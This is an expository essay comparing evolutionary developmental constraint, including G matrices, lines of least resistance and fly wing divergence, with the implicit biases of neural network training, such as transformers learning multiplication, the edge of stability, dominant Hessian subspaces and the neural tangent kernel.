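One possible remedy is to change the loss so that it favours the better solution. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used an objective that adds the length of a description of the network to its errors on the data. On an algorithmic task, a hand-built solution that generalised well also did well on this objective. Standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such solutions even though the objective favoured them, and the paper leaves this problem to future work.

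### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication is a case in which researchers have found several ways to make a missing solution reachable. To multiply 12 by 34, one adds the products that belong to each column. The units column gives $2 \times 4 = 8$. The tens column gives $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives $1 \times 3$ plus the carry, or 4, and the answer is 408. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry into column $k$, then

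$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

The digit is the remainder when $\hat{c}_k$ is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole part of the quotient. The middle digits of a long product are the hardest because they depend on the most digit products and on a sequence of earlier carries.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers and write only the answer. It got about 81 per cent of the digits right but less than 1 per cent of the complete answers. It learned the outer digits but never learned four of the middle ones. Training for 60 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 13 did not help, and neither did using 12 layers. A much larger model may do better, since they cite a pretrained model with two billion parameters that reached 95 per cent.

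The same two-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained with a curriculum called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, every training example included the worked steps between the question and the answer. After each epoch, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until the network had to answer directly. After training, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and the second layer retrieved the ones needed for the answer.

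Bai and colleagues also kept the original examples and added an auxiliary loss that trained the network to predict $\hat{c}_k$ internally at each answer position, which produced 99 per cent accuracy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2017, when they trained networks to compute the parity of several images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. A network also trained on the label of each image learned far faster than one trained only on the final parity. With enough images, the network trained only on the final parity made no progress.

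The format of the numbers also seems to matter. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications. Three runs with a space between digits got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of the answers right, while a run without spaces got 1 per cent. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there was only one run without spaces. They suggest that each space gives the network a place to prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. When they replaced the network's internal state at one space with the state from an example with a different carry, the digit usually changed to match, in up to 84 per cent of cases for one middle column. The network therefore seems to use something like a real carry.

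Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the difficulty of learning multiplication comes from how researchers set out the problem. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly to this grid, learned from numbers of up to 6 bits and then correctly multiplied 4,096-bit numbers. Other architectures, including transformers, learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat those steps on longer numbers.

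This shows that carries do not make multiplication inherently hard. It does not show that training can discover the method, because Wei's network learned from correct examples of each step. Wei also reports that another group raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent by combining changes to its training, but this worked only for numbers of a fixed length.

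Intermediate steps help only if they cover the difficult part. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models that wrote out their working but still scored 0 per cent on multi-digit multiplication. Asked for $983 \times 43$, one model correctly listed the partial products 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, which add up to 42,269, but answered 43,992. The format required it to add all the partial products, as many as nine, in one step without a running total.

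### Why training misses these functions

The explanations for empty regions of a morphospace also apply to these functions. Poor performance cannot explain why training fails to find the correct parity function, because that function has the lowest loss. But its partial solutions do no better than chance, so the loss does not favor keeping them. Parity is like a useful form whose intermediate stages are all neutral, whereas the intermediate stages of a staircase function are useful in themselves.

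Too little training time explains some apparent failures. Someone who stopped a network halfway through learning a three-bit parity would probably conclude that it was learning nothing. Too little time is a weaker explanation for the failure of the two-layer multiplication network, which had stopped improving long before its training ended.

The choice of measurement can exaggerate a gap, as it can with fossil shells. The multiplication network looks almost useless if researchers count complete answers, but it gets most of the individual digits right. It still fails on the middle digits, however its answers are scored. Putting spaces between the digits changes the network's input, not just the scoring.

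That leaves the training process, which corresponds to development if one compares training to an animal's growth. The multiplication experiments are the best evidence that training is the constraint, because the same two-layer architecture got under 1 per cent, 99 per cent or 100 per cent of the answers right, depending on how Bai and colleagues trained it. Maynard Smith and his co-authors would have called this constraint local, since changing the process removes it. The difficulty of learning noisy parities is closer to a universal constraint, if computer scientists are right about it.

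## Does evolution follow the directions in which traits vary most?

Missing shells and functions that training never finds are extreme cases of constraint. Even where every form is possible, a developmental bias might make evolution faster in some directions than in others. Biologists can measure how much heritable variation a population has in each direction, then check whether related species differ most in the same directions. They often do, but the pattern holds over such long periods that a shortage of variants in the other directions can't easily explain it.

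### The G matrix

The equation $R = h^2 S$ predicts how one trait responds to a breeder's selection. Traits can affect each other's evolution because a single gene often influences more than one of them (pleiotropy). The G matrix is a table with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits in the other entries. A covariance is positive when parents that pass on a high value of one trait also tend to pass on a high value of the other.

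In 1979 Russell Lande, one of the geneticists who later defended selection against the claims for constraint, used this matrix to predict evolution over one generation:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in the average of each trait. The selection gradient $\beta$ measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. Suppose that two traits each have a variance of 1 and that their covariance is 0.9:

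$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If selection favours a higher value of the first trait only, then $\beta = (1, 0)$ and the averages change by $(1, 0.9)$, so the second trait rises almost as much as the first even though it does not affect fitness. If selection favours a rise in both traits, $\beta = (1, 1)$ and each average rises by 1.9. If selection is just as strong but favours a rise in the first and a fall in the second, $\beta = (1, -1)$ and the averages change by only $0.1$ and $-0.1$, which is 19 times slower than when selection favours a rise in both.

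Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, define the evolvability of a population in the direction of $\beta$ as

$$e(\beta) = \frac{\beta^{T} G \beta}{|\beta|^2}$$

In the example, evolvability is 1.9 when both traits rise and 0.1 when they move apart. Hansen and Houle also define conditional evolvability, which assumes that selection prevents change in any other direction. The first trait has an evolvability of 1, but its conditional evolvability is only 0.19 if selection holds the second trait constant. Most of the variation in the first trait then can't contribute to its evolution, because it comes with changes in the second trait that selection opposes.

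The bias toward the direction in which traits vary most need not last. Suppose the best form is 10 units higher in the first trait and no different in the second, and the selection gradient is always a tenth of the remaining distance in each trait. After ten generations, the population has moved 4.9 units in the first trait and 3.9 in the second, mostly following the direction in which it varies most. After 300 generations, it has moved 9.8 units in the first trait and 0.2 in the second. Gradient descent approaches a solution unevenly in much the same way, but its speed in each direction depends on the curvature of the loss instead of the genetic variance.

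In Amundson's terms, this G matrix is a constraint on adaptation only until the population reaches the best form. If the covariance were exactly 1, the population would have no variation for moving the traits apart and would never reach that form. The colours of the *Bicyclus* eyespots may be close to that case.

### Genetic lines of least resistance

In *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, Dolph Schluter (1996) tested whether species had diverged in the direction of greatest genetic variance, which he called $g_{max}$, or the "genetic line of least resistance". He predicted that recently separated species would differ mostly along this line, that this tendency would fade with time, and that species would diverge less if selection pushed them in some other direction.

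His own data came from threespine sticklebacks, small fish that colonised the lakes of coastal British Columbia at the end of the last ice age. He caught parents in Enos Lake on Vancouver Island, raised offspring from 67 families in the laboratory, and measured five traits: body length, body depth, mouth width, and the number and length of the gill rakers, which are bristles that affect how well the fish feed. The line of least resistance accounted for 71 per cent of the genetic variance. Along it, the fish ranged from short and slender, with narrow mouths and many long gill rakers, to long and deep-bodied, with wide mouths and few, short gill rakers.

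The main direction of difference between stickleback populations was only 18° from this line. Two random directions among five traits would be about 68° apart on average. Schluter then used published data on Galápagos finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, and found an average angle of about 35° across all the groups. The two flycatcher species differed very little, and in a direction far from the line of least resistance. In general, species that diverged in directions further from the line had diverged less.

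The pattern held for species that had separated up to about four million years ago. The angle seemed to increase with time, as Schluter had predicted, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Schluter thought constraint was a reasonable explanation, even though selection doesn't usually push in one direction for long. If a population has several fitness peaks within reach, it will tend to climb the one closest to its line of least resistance. This resembles an implicit bias, because the peaks may be equally high.

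He could not rule out that the same selection had shaped both the G matrix and the differences between species. For example, a lake might offer plankton in open water and larger prey on the bottom. Fish with narrow mouths and many gill rakers do well on plankton, and fish with wide mouths and few gill rakers do well on the bottom, while other combinations do badly. Over time, selection might produce a population that varies mostly between these two types. If the population later split into a species for each food, the two would differ along the line of least resistance because selection had favored the same two combinations of traits before and after the split.

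Schluter proposed comparing G matrices from populations under different kinds of selection. He knew of only one such study, on small crustaceans called amphipods. In that study, the genetic correlations between eye and antenna traits were stronger in two cave populations than in two spring populations, but nobody had shown that the difference was adaptive.

Interbreeding between species could also make the G matrix resemble the differences between them. Schluter considered this less likely, partly because the flycatchers interbreed and still don't fit the pattern.

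### Fish that adapt in a different direction

Species diverge by genetic drift as well as by selection. Drift is the random change in how common variants are from one generation to the next, and even without selection it produces the most change in the directions with the most genetic variance. A close match between variation and divergence therefore does not show that variation has restricted adaptation.

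McGuigan, Chenoweth and Blows (2005), in *Phenotypic Divergence along Lines of Genetic Variance*, separated the effects of selection and drift in Australian rainbow fish. Stream populations of two species had repeatedly colonised lakes and evolved a similar new body shape, which is good evidence of selection. The eight populations together differed mainly along the direction of greatest genetic variance. But the change from stream shape to lake shape followed directions with relatively little genetic variance. Populations in the same kind of habitat differed roughly in proportion to the genetic variance, as expected under drift. So an overall comparison, like Schluter's for sticklebacks, can make the constraint on adaptation look stronger than it is.

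Selection can also change the pattern of variation, as Schluter's alternative requires. De Lisle, Bolnick and Stuart (2024), in *Predictable and Divergent Change in the Multivariate P Matrix during Parallel Adaptation*, compared 35 stickleback populations, including 16 pairs from a lake and an adjoining stream. Traits that varied most within populations also tended to differ most between them, but the pattern of variation had itself diverged. For the lake and stream pairs, a formula for how selection uses up variance explained more than 30 per cent of that divergence. The fish were wild, so differences in their surroundings may have contributed, and the team measured visible variation, not G itself.

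### Forty million years of fly wings

New mutations are better evidence than G of what development produces, because past selection has already altered G. For *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (2017), Houle, Bolstad and colleagues measured more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives. They recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet and converted these into wing size and 20 measures of shape.

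The study compared three matrices. M describes the variation that new mutations add in each generation, estimated from two inbred stocks of *Drosophila melanogaster*. G describes the heritable variation in a single population from Florida. R describes how fast species have diverged in each direction over at least 40 million years. M and R matched closely. The slope of log divergence against log mutational variance was 1.02, so a direction with ten times as much mutational variance had about ten times as much divergence. Mutational variance explained 92 per cent of the variation in divergence between directions, or 67 per cent when M was estimated from flies that carried only one copy of each mutation.

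The wings have evolved extremely slowly, which weakens the evidence they provide for a developmental constraint. Drift alone would have produced more than 10,000 times as much divergence. Houle and colleagues estimate that 187 generations of mutation, less than two decades at ten generations a year, supply as much variance as a million years of wing evolution. Breeders can also change wing shape by several genetic standard deviations in tens of generations, whereas the wings evolved by an average of 0.7 genetic standard deviations in a million years.

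A shortage of variants can't explain slow evolution where variants are plentiful. Houle and colleagues worked out what various kinds of selection should produce, but none of the predictions fully matched how fly wings evolved.

| What happens to the wings | Speed of divergence | Slope of divergence against mutation | Resemblance between close relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, with no selection | Fast | 1 | Strong |
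| Selection for ever larger or smaller values, in changing directions | Fast | 2 | Strong |
| The best shape drifts slowly, without limit | Slow | About 0 | Strong |
| The best shape jumps about at random | Slow | 0 | None |
| The best shape wanders at moderate speed but tends to return | Slow | 0 to 1 | Weak |
| Observed in flies | Slow | About 1 | Strong |

When the best shape drifts slowly, the slope is near zero because populations can track it closely. Species then differ because their best shapes differ, and the amount of variation in each direction has little effect on those differences.

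### Differences between a fly's two wings

M reflects both development and which parts of the genome mutate most often. Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, measured development more directly. As with bristles, small random differences between a fly's left and right wings are accidents of development. Rohner and Berger measured these differences in 87 males of *Sepsis punctum*, a small black fly, and called the resulting matrix D.

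D closely matched the heritable variation within the species. It explained 77 per cent of the variation across directions in how far 36 sepsid species and subspecies had diverged. It also matched M in *Drosophila*, whose last common ancestor with *Sepsis* lived about 64 million years ago. D matched divergence within the *Drosophila* group less closely, at 38 per cent.

The results were mixed over shorter periods. *Sepsis* wings change shape with the temperature the flies grow at, and populations from different latitudes have evolved different shapes, probably as adaptations to climate. D was not significantly aligned with the effect of temperature and was only moderately aligned with the differences between latitudes. These results fit the constraint explanation poorly, because it predicts that the bias should be strongest in recent adaptations.

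*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 900 species across 185 million years, using photographs and scientific drawings of wings. Rohner and Berger compared drawings with photographs of the same species and found the drawings accurate enough. Divergence between fly families was still strongly correlated with both D (0.87) and M (0.89), though it increased less than proportionally with either.

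They also tested whether wings had evolved faster on branches of the family tree where the change followed a direction of high developmental variability, as expected if development constrains evolution. The correlation between evolutionary rate and variability was slightly negative, and well below the correlation in simulations of drift. This is hard to reconcile with Schluter's result for vertebrates, in which species that departed from the line of least resistance had diverged less.

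### Why the match lasts so long

In *Does lack of evolvability constrain adaptation?*, Voje, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) note that natural populations have enough heritable variation to adapt quickly, which suggests that the amount of variation should soon stop mattering. Yet it often predicts how far populations have diverged much later. Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2024) call this the "paradox of predictability". In the worked example, the population reached the best form in a few hundred generations (about 30 years for fruit flies) despite a covariance of 0.9.

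Mutations that improve a wing may usually do harm elsewhere in the body, which would make much of the variation unusable. If only one mutation in many thousands were harmless, evolution would be slow but could still follow the supply of usable variants. Houle and colleagues found that harmful side effects within the wing itself would reduce its evolvability about tenfold, so side effects on other traits would have to account for the rest of the slowdown. The harmful share of mutations would also have to be about the same in every direction, or M and R would not match so closely. The researchers considered this implausible.

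Rohner and Berger studied 71 genetic lines of the fly *Sepsis punctum* to test whether unusual wings were linked to harmful changes in other traits. Lines with unusual wings did not have lower fertility, survival or lifespan, or slower development. The flies lived in small vials, which limited the effect of flying ability, so any reduction in fitness should have come from other traits. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment could have missed subtle effects.

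A second explanation is that selection changes direction too often for populations to keep up. In *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024) studied fossils and living species and found that evolvability predicted divergence among populations and, less strongly, among species. After rejecting several other explanations, they proposed that populations track rapid environmental fluctuations around a stable average.

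The worked example shows how this could happen if the best form moves 10 units away for five generations and then returns. In the direction of high variance, a population closes 19 per cent of the gap in each generation, so it moves 6.5 units over the five generations. In the direction of low variance, it closes 1 per cent in each generation and moves 0.5 units. Populations at different stages of such fluctuations will differ most in the directions in which they vary most, but they will never move far apart, because the best form keeps returning to the same place. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Unlocking the secrets of evolution* (2024), the results suggest that the environment was fairly stable in the past, whereas climate change now shifts conditions mostly in one direction.

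This explanation fits populations better than it fits fly families. Most of the divergence that Holstad and colleagues studied took less than a million years. If populations only fluctuate around a shared average, close relatives should soon resemble each other no more than distant ones. But Rohner and Berger found that the family tree accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in wing shape between fly families, so fly wings have accumulated differences over a very long time.

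### Selection on development and selection on size

Rohner and Berger favour a version of the alternative that Schluter could not exclude, in which long-lasting selection for certain combinations of wing traits shaped M, D and R. This would explain why the three match. The evidence from new mutations doesn't rule it out, since selection may have influenced what mutations do. Models of how such a bias evolves differ on how easily selection can produce it.

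One possible explanation is selection on how wing shape changes with size. Larger flies have somewhat differently shaped wings, and this relationship was aligned with both D and R. But when Rohner and Berger removed its effect from the divergence data, the correlations with M and D were still about 0.8, so size-related changes in shape can't be the whole explanation.

Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes that selection acts mainly on wing size and affects wing shape only indirectly. Most mutations that change shape also change size, so when selection removes flies whose wings are too large or too small, it removes their shape mutations as well. Shape would therefore evolve slowly, but it would still vary and diverge most in the directions in which mutation changes it most.

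Cai simulated 20 populations of 500 individuals for 20,000 generations, using the M matrix that Houle and colleagues had measured and selecting only on size. Both G and the divergence between populations matched M, and strong selection on size made shape diverge about 100 times more slowly than it would have under drift alone. Real wings have also lost more genetic variance in size than in shape, relative to the amount that mutation supplies. The ratio of G to M is 72 for size and has a median of 347 for measures of shape.

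A hundredfold slowdown is much smaller than the 10,000-fold slowdown in real wings. Cai suggests that stronger selection or a more stable best size could explain the difference, but nobody has shown that selection on fly wings is strong enough. The simulation also covers only about 2,000 years, assuming ten generations a year, so any conclusion about 40 million years requires a large extrapolation.

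Cai's explanation leaves open why mutations affect size and shape together, and it depends on M staying much the same for tens of millions of years. The evidence that M was this stable is indirect. G is similar in *Drosophila* and *Sepsis*, but selection could have kept G stable even if M changed. Measuring M in several distantly related flies would test the assumption. If M differed between lineages in the same way as the selection on them, the case for selection shaping development would be much stronger. If M were the same in all of them, the flies could have inherited a fixed way of building wings, or selection could have favoured the same combinations of size and shape throughout.

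## Does gradient descent follow the directions in which the loss curves most?

Like selection, gradient descent moves faster in some directions than in others, and the simplest reason is the curvature of the loss. Suppose that a network has two weights and that $x$ and $y$ measure how far each is from its best value. Near that point the loss might be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10x^2 + 0.1y^2\right)$$

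The curvature is 10 along $x$ and 0.1 along $y$. The slope along $x$ is $10x$, so with a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. It multiplies $y$ by $1 - 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.995$. After ten steps, $x$ has shrunk to about 0.001 of its original size and $y$ to about 0.95.

If both errors start at 1, the steep direction accounts for 99 per cent of the loss at first and almost none of it ten steps later. After that, any progress must come from the flat direction, where the error takes about 1,400 steps to shrink to 0.001. Gradient descent therefore favours the steep direction strongly but briefly, like the population that first evolved along its direction of greatest variance and later corrected its course.

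The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector.

### The edge of stability

A larger step size speeds up learning in the flat direction, but only up to a point. Each step multiplies the error in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. If $\gamma\lambda$ is greater than 2, this factor is below $-1$, so the error changes sign and grows at every step. Training is therefore stable only if

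$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\gamma}$$

In the example, the steep direction limits the step size to 0.2. Just below that limit, the flat direction still takes more than 300 steps.

The curvature in this example is fixed, but a network's curvature changes as its weights move. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, and measured the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They reported that the sharpness rose to $2/\gamma$ and stayed at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods.

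Alex Damian and colleagues explained why training does not diverge at this point. Once the sharpness exceeds $2/\gamma$, the weights swing back and forth along the direction in which the loss curves most. Because the loss is not exactly quadratic, these swings also slowly push the weights towards regions of lower sharpness.

The step size is not part of the loss, yet it rules out some minima. It is less clear whether it rules out any functions. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, $a$, and then by another, $b$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ computes the same function and has zero loss, but the sharpness is $a^2 + b^2$, which varies between pairs. It is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. With a step size of 0.05, the limit on sharpness is 40, so gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not at the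 second.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, found that the limit on sharpness can affect what a network learns. They trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 small images. When it reached the edge of stability, they made two copies, continued training one as before and halved the other's step size, which doubled its limit on sharpness. The copy that stayed at the edge was faster to learn images that the researchers had pushed far from the average of their class, and ordinary images with wrong labels. The other copy was faster to learn typical images and images near the boundary between the classes. The researchers compared the copies at equal values of step size times number of steps, so faster progress per step does not by itself explain the difference. The effect also appeared in other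 architectures but weakened as the number of classes grew.

Small batches in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) add noise to the gradient. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), this noise enlarges the swings along the steepest direction, so the sharpness settles below $2/\gamma$, and smaller batches lead to flatter solutions. But SGD doesn't always prefer flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that SGD minimises the fluctuation of the gradient, which approximates sharpness well only if the noise in the labels is equal in all directions.

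### Does learning happen in the steepest directions?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, proposed that gradient descent takes place mostly in the few directions in which the loss curves most. Earlier work had shown that when a network sorts inputs into $k$ classes, its Hessian has about $k$ large eigenvalues, while the rest are close to zero. Gur-Ari and his colleagues measured how much of the gradient lay in the $k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. The share started small but soon rose nearly to 1. In a network with about 90,000 weights that sorted handwritten digits into ten classes, almost all of the gradient soon lay in ten directions.

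These directions also seemed to change little after the first hundred or so steps. The loss should fall by about $\gamma$ times the squared length of the gradient at each step, so a step that used only the part of the gradient in the top directions should have reduced the loss nearly as much as a full step. The researchers suggested that learning might happen in a small, slowly changing part of weight space, but they did not train a network within it.

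Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks on images and text until more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length lay in the directions in which the loss curves most, which they called the dominant subspace. When they then kept only the part of each update in that subspace, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. One network was only 53 per cent accurate on its training examples at the time of the switch, so it had not finished learning.

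The gradient lies mostly in the dominant subspace, the directions in which the loss curves most, mainly because of noise from small batches. When Song and his colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at a small step size, the gradient left this subspace almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. They explained this with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$, the average of two training examples' losses, $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$. At the point $(0.01, 0.5)$, the gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, which points almost entirely in the steep direction, $x$. But that direction contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while the flat direction, $y$, contributes 0.125.

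Suppose we now take one step of size 0.0001 using one randomly chosen example. The noise in the steep direction moves $x$ to either 0.004 or 0.014, which on average raises the steep part of the loss from 0.05 to 0.053. The same step in the flat direction lowers the flat part by 0.000025. This tiny improvement accumulates, whereas the noise keeps pushing $x$ away from zero as fast as the gradient pulls it back. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, proved that this is typical of quadratic losses with many weights. If the steep and flat curvatures are far enough apart, there is a range of step sizes at which updates in the steep directions raise the loss and updates in the flat ones lower it.

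Other groups have repeated the main result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, reproduced it in a small transformer and then scaled the two parts of the update separately. Larger steps in the dominant directions caused more spikes in the loss but hardly changed the speed of learning. Tripling the steps in the other directions made training much faster, but tripling both made it diverge. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, got the same result when several copies of a network trained separately and averaged their weights at intervals.

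The dominant directions are still useful. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) removed them from the start of training instead of partway through. At small step sizes, the networks did about as well as with ordinary SGD, but at larger ones the sharpness kept growing and training often diverged. When the researchers kept only the dominant directions from step 30 on, the network made progress until around step 50. They got the best accuracy on new images when the dominant directions had a relatively large share of the update, although training loss fell faster when the other directions did. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* likewise argues that these directions matter for controlling sharpness and not for reducing the loss.

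The dominant subspace may also be less stable than Gur-Ari and his colleagues thought. Networks with nearly identical weights have similar Hessians, so a small step size is enough to make the top directions look stable. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, corrected for this by dividing the change in the subspace by the distance the weights had moved. With ten classes, the top nine directions were stable by this measure in two of their settings. A third network lost this stability, even though its subspace barely changed from step to step. The nine directions nearly matched the differences between each class's average gradient and the overall average.

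The loss falls first in the directions where it curves most, but this phase is short. For most of training, the gradient points towards these directions because noise or oscillation keeps disturbing the weights along them, while lasting progress comes from flatter directions. The closest counterpart in the comparison with Schluter's sticklebacks would be populations that fluctuate most along their line of least resistance while adapting slowly in another direction.

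### A different "bulk"

Song and his colleagues called everything outside the dominant subspace the bulk subspace. Belrose and Scherlis (2024) used "bulk" for a different subspace in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, and found that training confined to it fails.

The training Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in the initial weights affects the final ones. In the quadratic example, ten steps multiply a change in $x$ by 0.001 and a change in $y$ by 0.95. These two factors are the matrix's singular values. Belrose and Scherlis calculated the matrix for a 4,810-weight network that recognised handwritten digits. Training magnified changes in roughly 500 directions, shrank them in about 750, and left them almost unchanged in about 3,000, which the researchers called the bulk.

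Song's bulk would contain all but ten of the 4,810 directions in this network. It would probably include most of Belrose and Scherlis's bulk, where the loss is almost completely flat, along with well over a thousand other directions where the loss has some slope. Learning can happen in those other directions, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Belrose and Scherlis's bulk is more relevant to developmental constraint because it hardly depends on what the network has to learn. It stayed much the same when they shuffled the labels, and it was similar across networks with different random starting weights. It nearly disappeared when they replaced the images with random noise. So the architecture and the inputs seem to determine most of the directions that training leaves unchanged. Moving the weights along the bulk directions has almost no effect on the network's answers to ordinary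 digits, but it does affect its answers to random noise or to digits with inverted colours. The training loss doesn't include those inputs, so the network's behaviour on them depends partly on its initial random weights.

### Which matrix corresponds to G?

In Lande's equation, $\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$, the matrix $G$ describes heritable variation and the selection gradient $\beta$ describes what selection favours. The Hessian is a poor counterpart for $G$ because it depends on the loss. In the update rule for the weights, $\Delta w = -\gamma \nabla L$, a single number, the learning rate $\gamma$, takes the place of $G$. It is as if every weight varied equally and independently, which is the assumption of isotropic variation that Gould criticised. The variation becomes uneven when changes in the weights become changes in the network's outputs.

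Let $f$ be the list of the network's outputs on a set of examples, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives, with a row for each example and a column for each weight. A small step changes the outputs by about $J\Delta w$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is $J^T \partial L/\partial f$, so

$$\Delta f \approx \gamma\, K \left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\right), \qquad K = JJ^T$$

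Jacot and colleagues introduced $K$, the neural tangent kernel, in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Each entry gives how much a training step on one example changes the output for another.

| | Evolution | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Average traits, $\bar{z}$ | Outputs, $f$ |
| Which changes are easy | $G$ | $\gamma K$ |
| Which changes would help | $\beta$ | $-\partial L/\partial f$ |

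The correspondence is exact for a very small network. Suppose that the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and that there are two inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.436)$. The kernel's entries are then the products of the inputs:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These are the same numbers as in the example of two correlated traits, so the outputs again change 19 times more at the first step if the loss favours raising both than if it favours raising one and lowering the other.

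The kernel also describes how a network's outputs vary when its weights change at random. If someone made many copies of a network and added small independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$ to all the weights, the outputs would vary among the copies with a covariance matrix of about $\sigma^2 K$. Keeping the copies with the lowest loss would then move the average outputs in roughly the direction that gradient descent takes. $K$ therefore plays much the same role as the mutational matrix $M$ in the studies of fly wings.

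The Hessian combines the kernel's information with the loss. Zakarin and Singh split it into two parts:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^T\, \ell_i''\, J_i + \text{a part from the curvature of the outputs}$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the output on example $i$, and $\ell_i''$ is the curvature of the loss on that example with respect to the output. In the networks studied, the first part was much larger than the second. For the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$, $\ell_i''$ is always 1, so the first part is $J^TJ/n$. The second part is proportional to the remaining errors and disappears as the network fits its examples.

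The matrices $J^TJ$ and $JJ^T$ have different sizes but the same non-zero eigenvalues. If $JJ^Tv = \kappa v$, multiplying both sides by $J^T$ gives

$$J^TJ\,(J^Tv) = \kappa\,(J^Tv)$$

so $\kappa$ is also an eigenvalue of $J^TJ$. For squared loss, the steep directions in weight space are therefore the ones that change the outputs most easily, and the main part of the Hessian has the kernel's eigenvalues divided by $n$.

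This simple relation fails for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, $\ell_i''$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. This second derivative falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. As a network becomes confident, its Hessian can shrink about 250-fold even if its outputs are as easy to change as before. A biologist who used the curvature of fitness to measure genetic variance would have a similar problem.

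### The order in which networks learn

The kernel's eigenvalues determine the order in which a network learns. With squared loss and a fixed kernel, each step multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\kappa$ by $1 - \gamma\kappa$, the same form as the factor for curvature in the first example. If nearby inputs have similar effects on the weights, the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues tend to be smooth.

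For example, suppose four inputs are arranged in a ring. The kernel is 1 between an input and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between opposite inputs, and the step size is 0.4.

| Pattern of errors around the ring | Eigenvalue | Error left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| All equal: $+, +, +, +$ | 2.25 | Almost none |
| Two halves: $+, +, -, -$ | 0.75 | 3% |
| Alternating: $+, -, +, -$ | 0.25 | 35% |

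The network learns the overall level first, then the difference between the two halves, and finally the alternating pattern. Researchers use the term "spectral bias" for this tendency to learn slow variation before fast variation. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues, who popularised the term in 2019, trained networks on mixtures of waves and found that the networks usually fitted the slow waves first.

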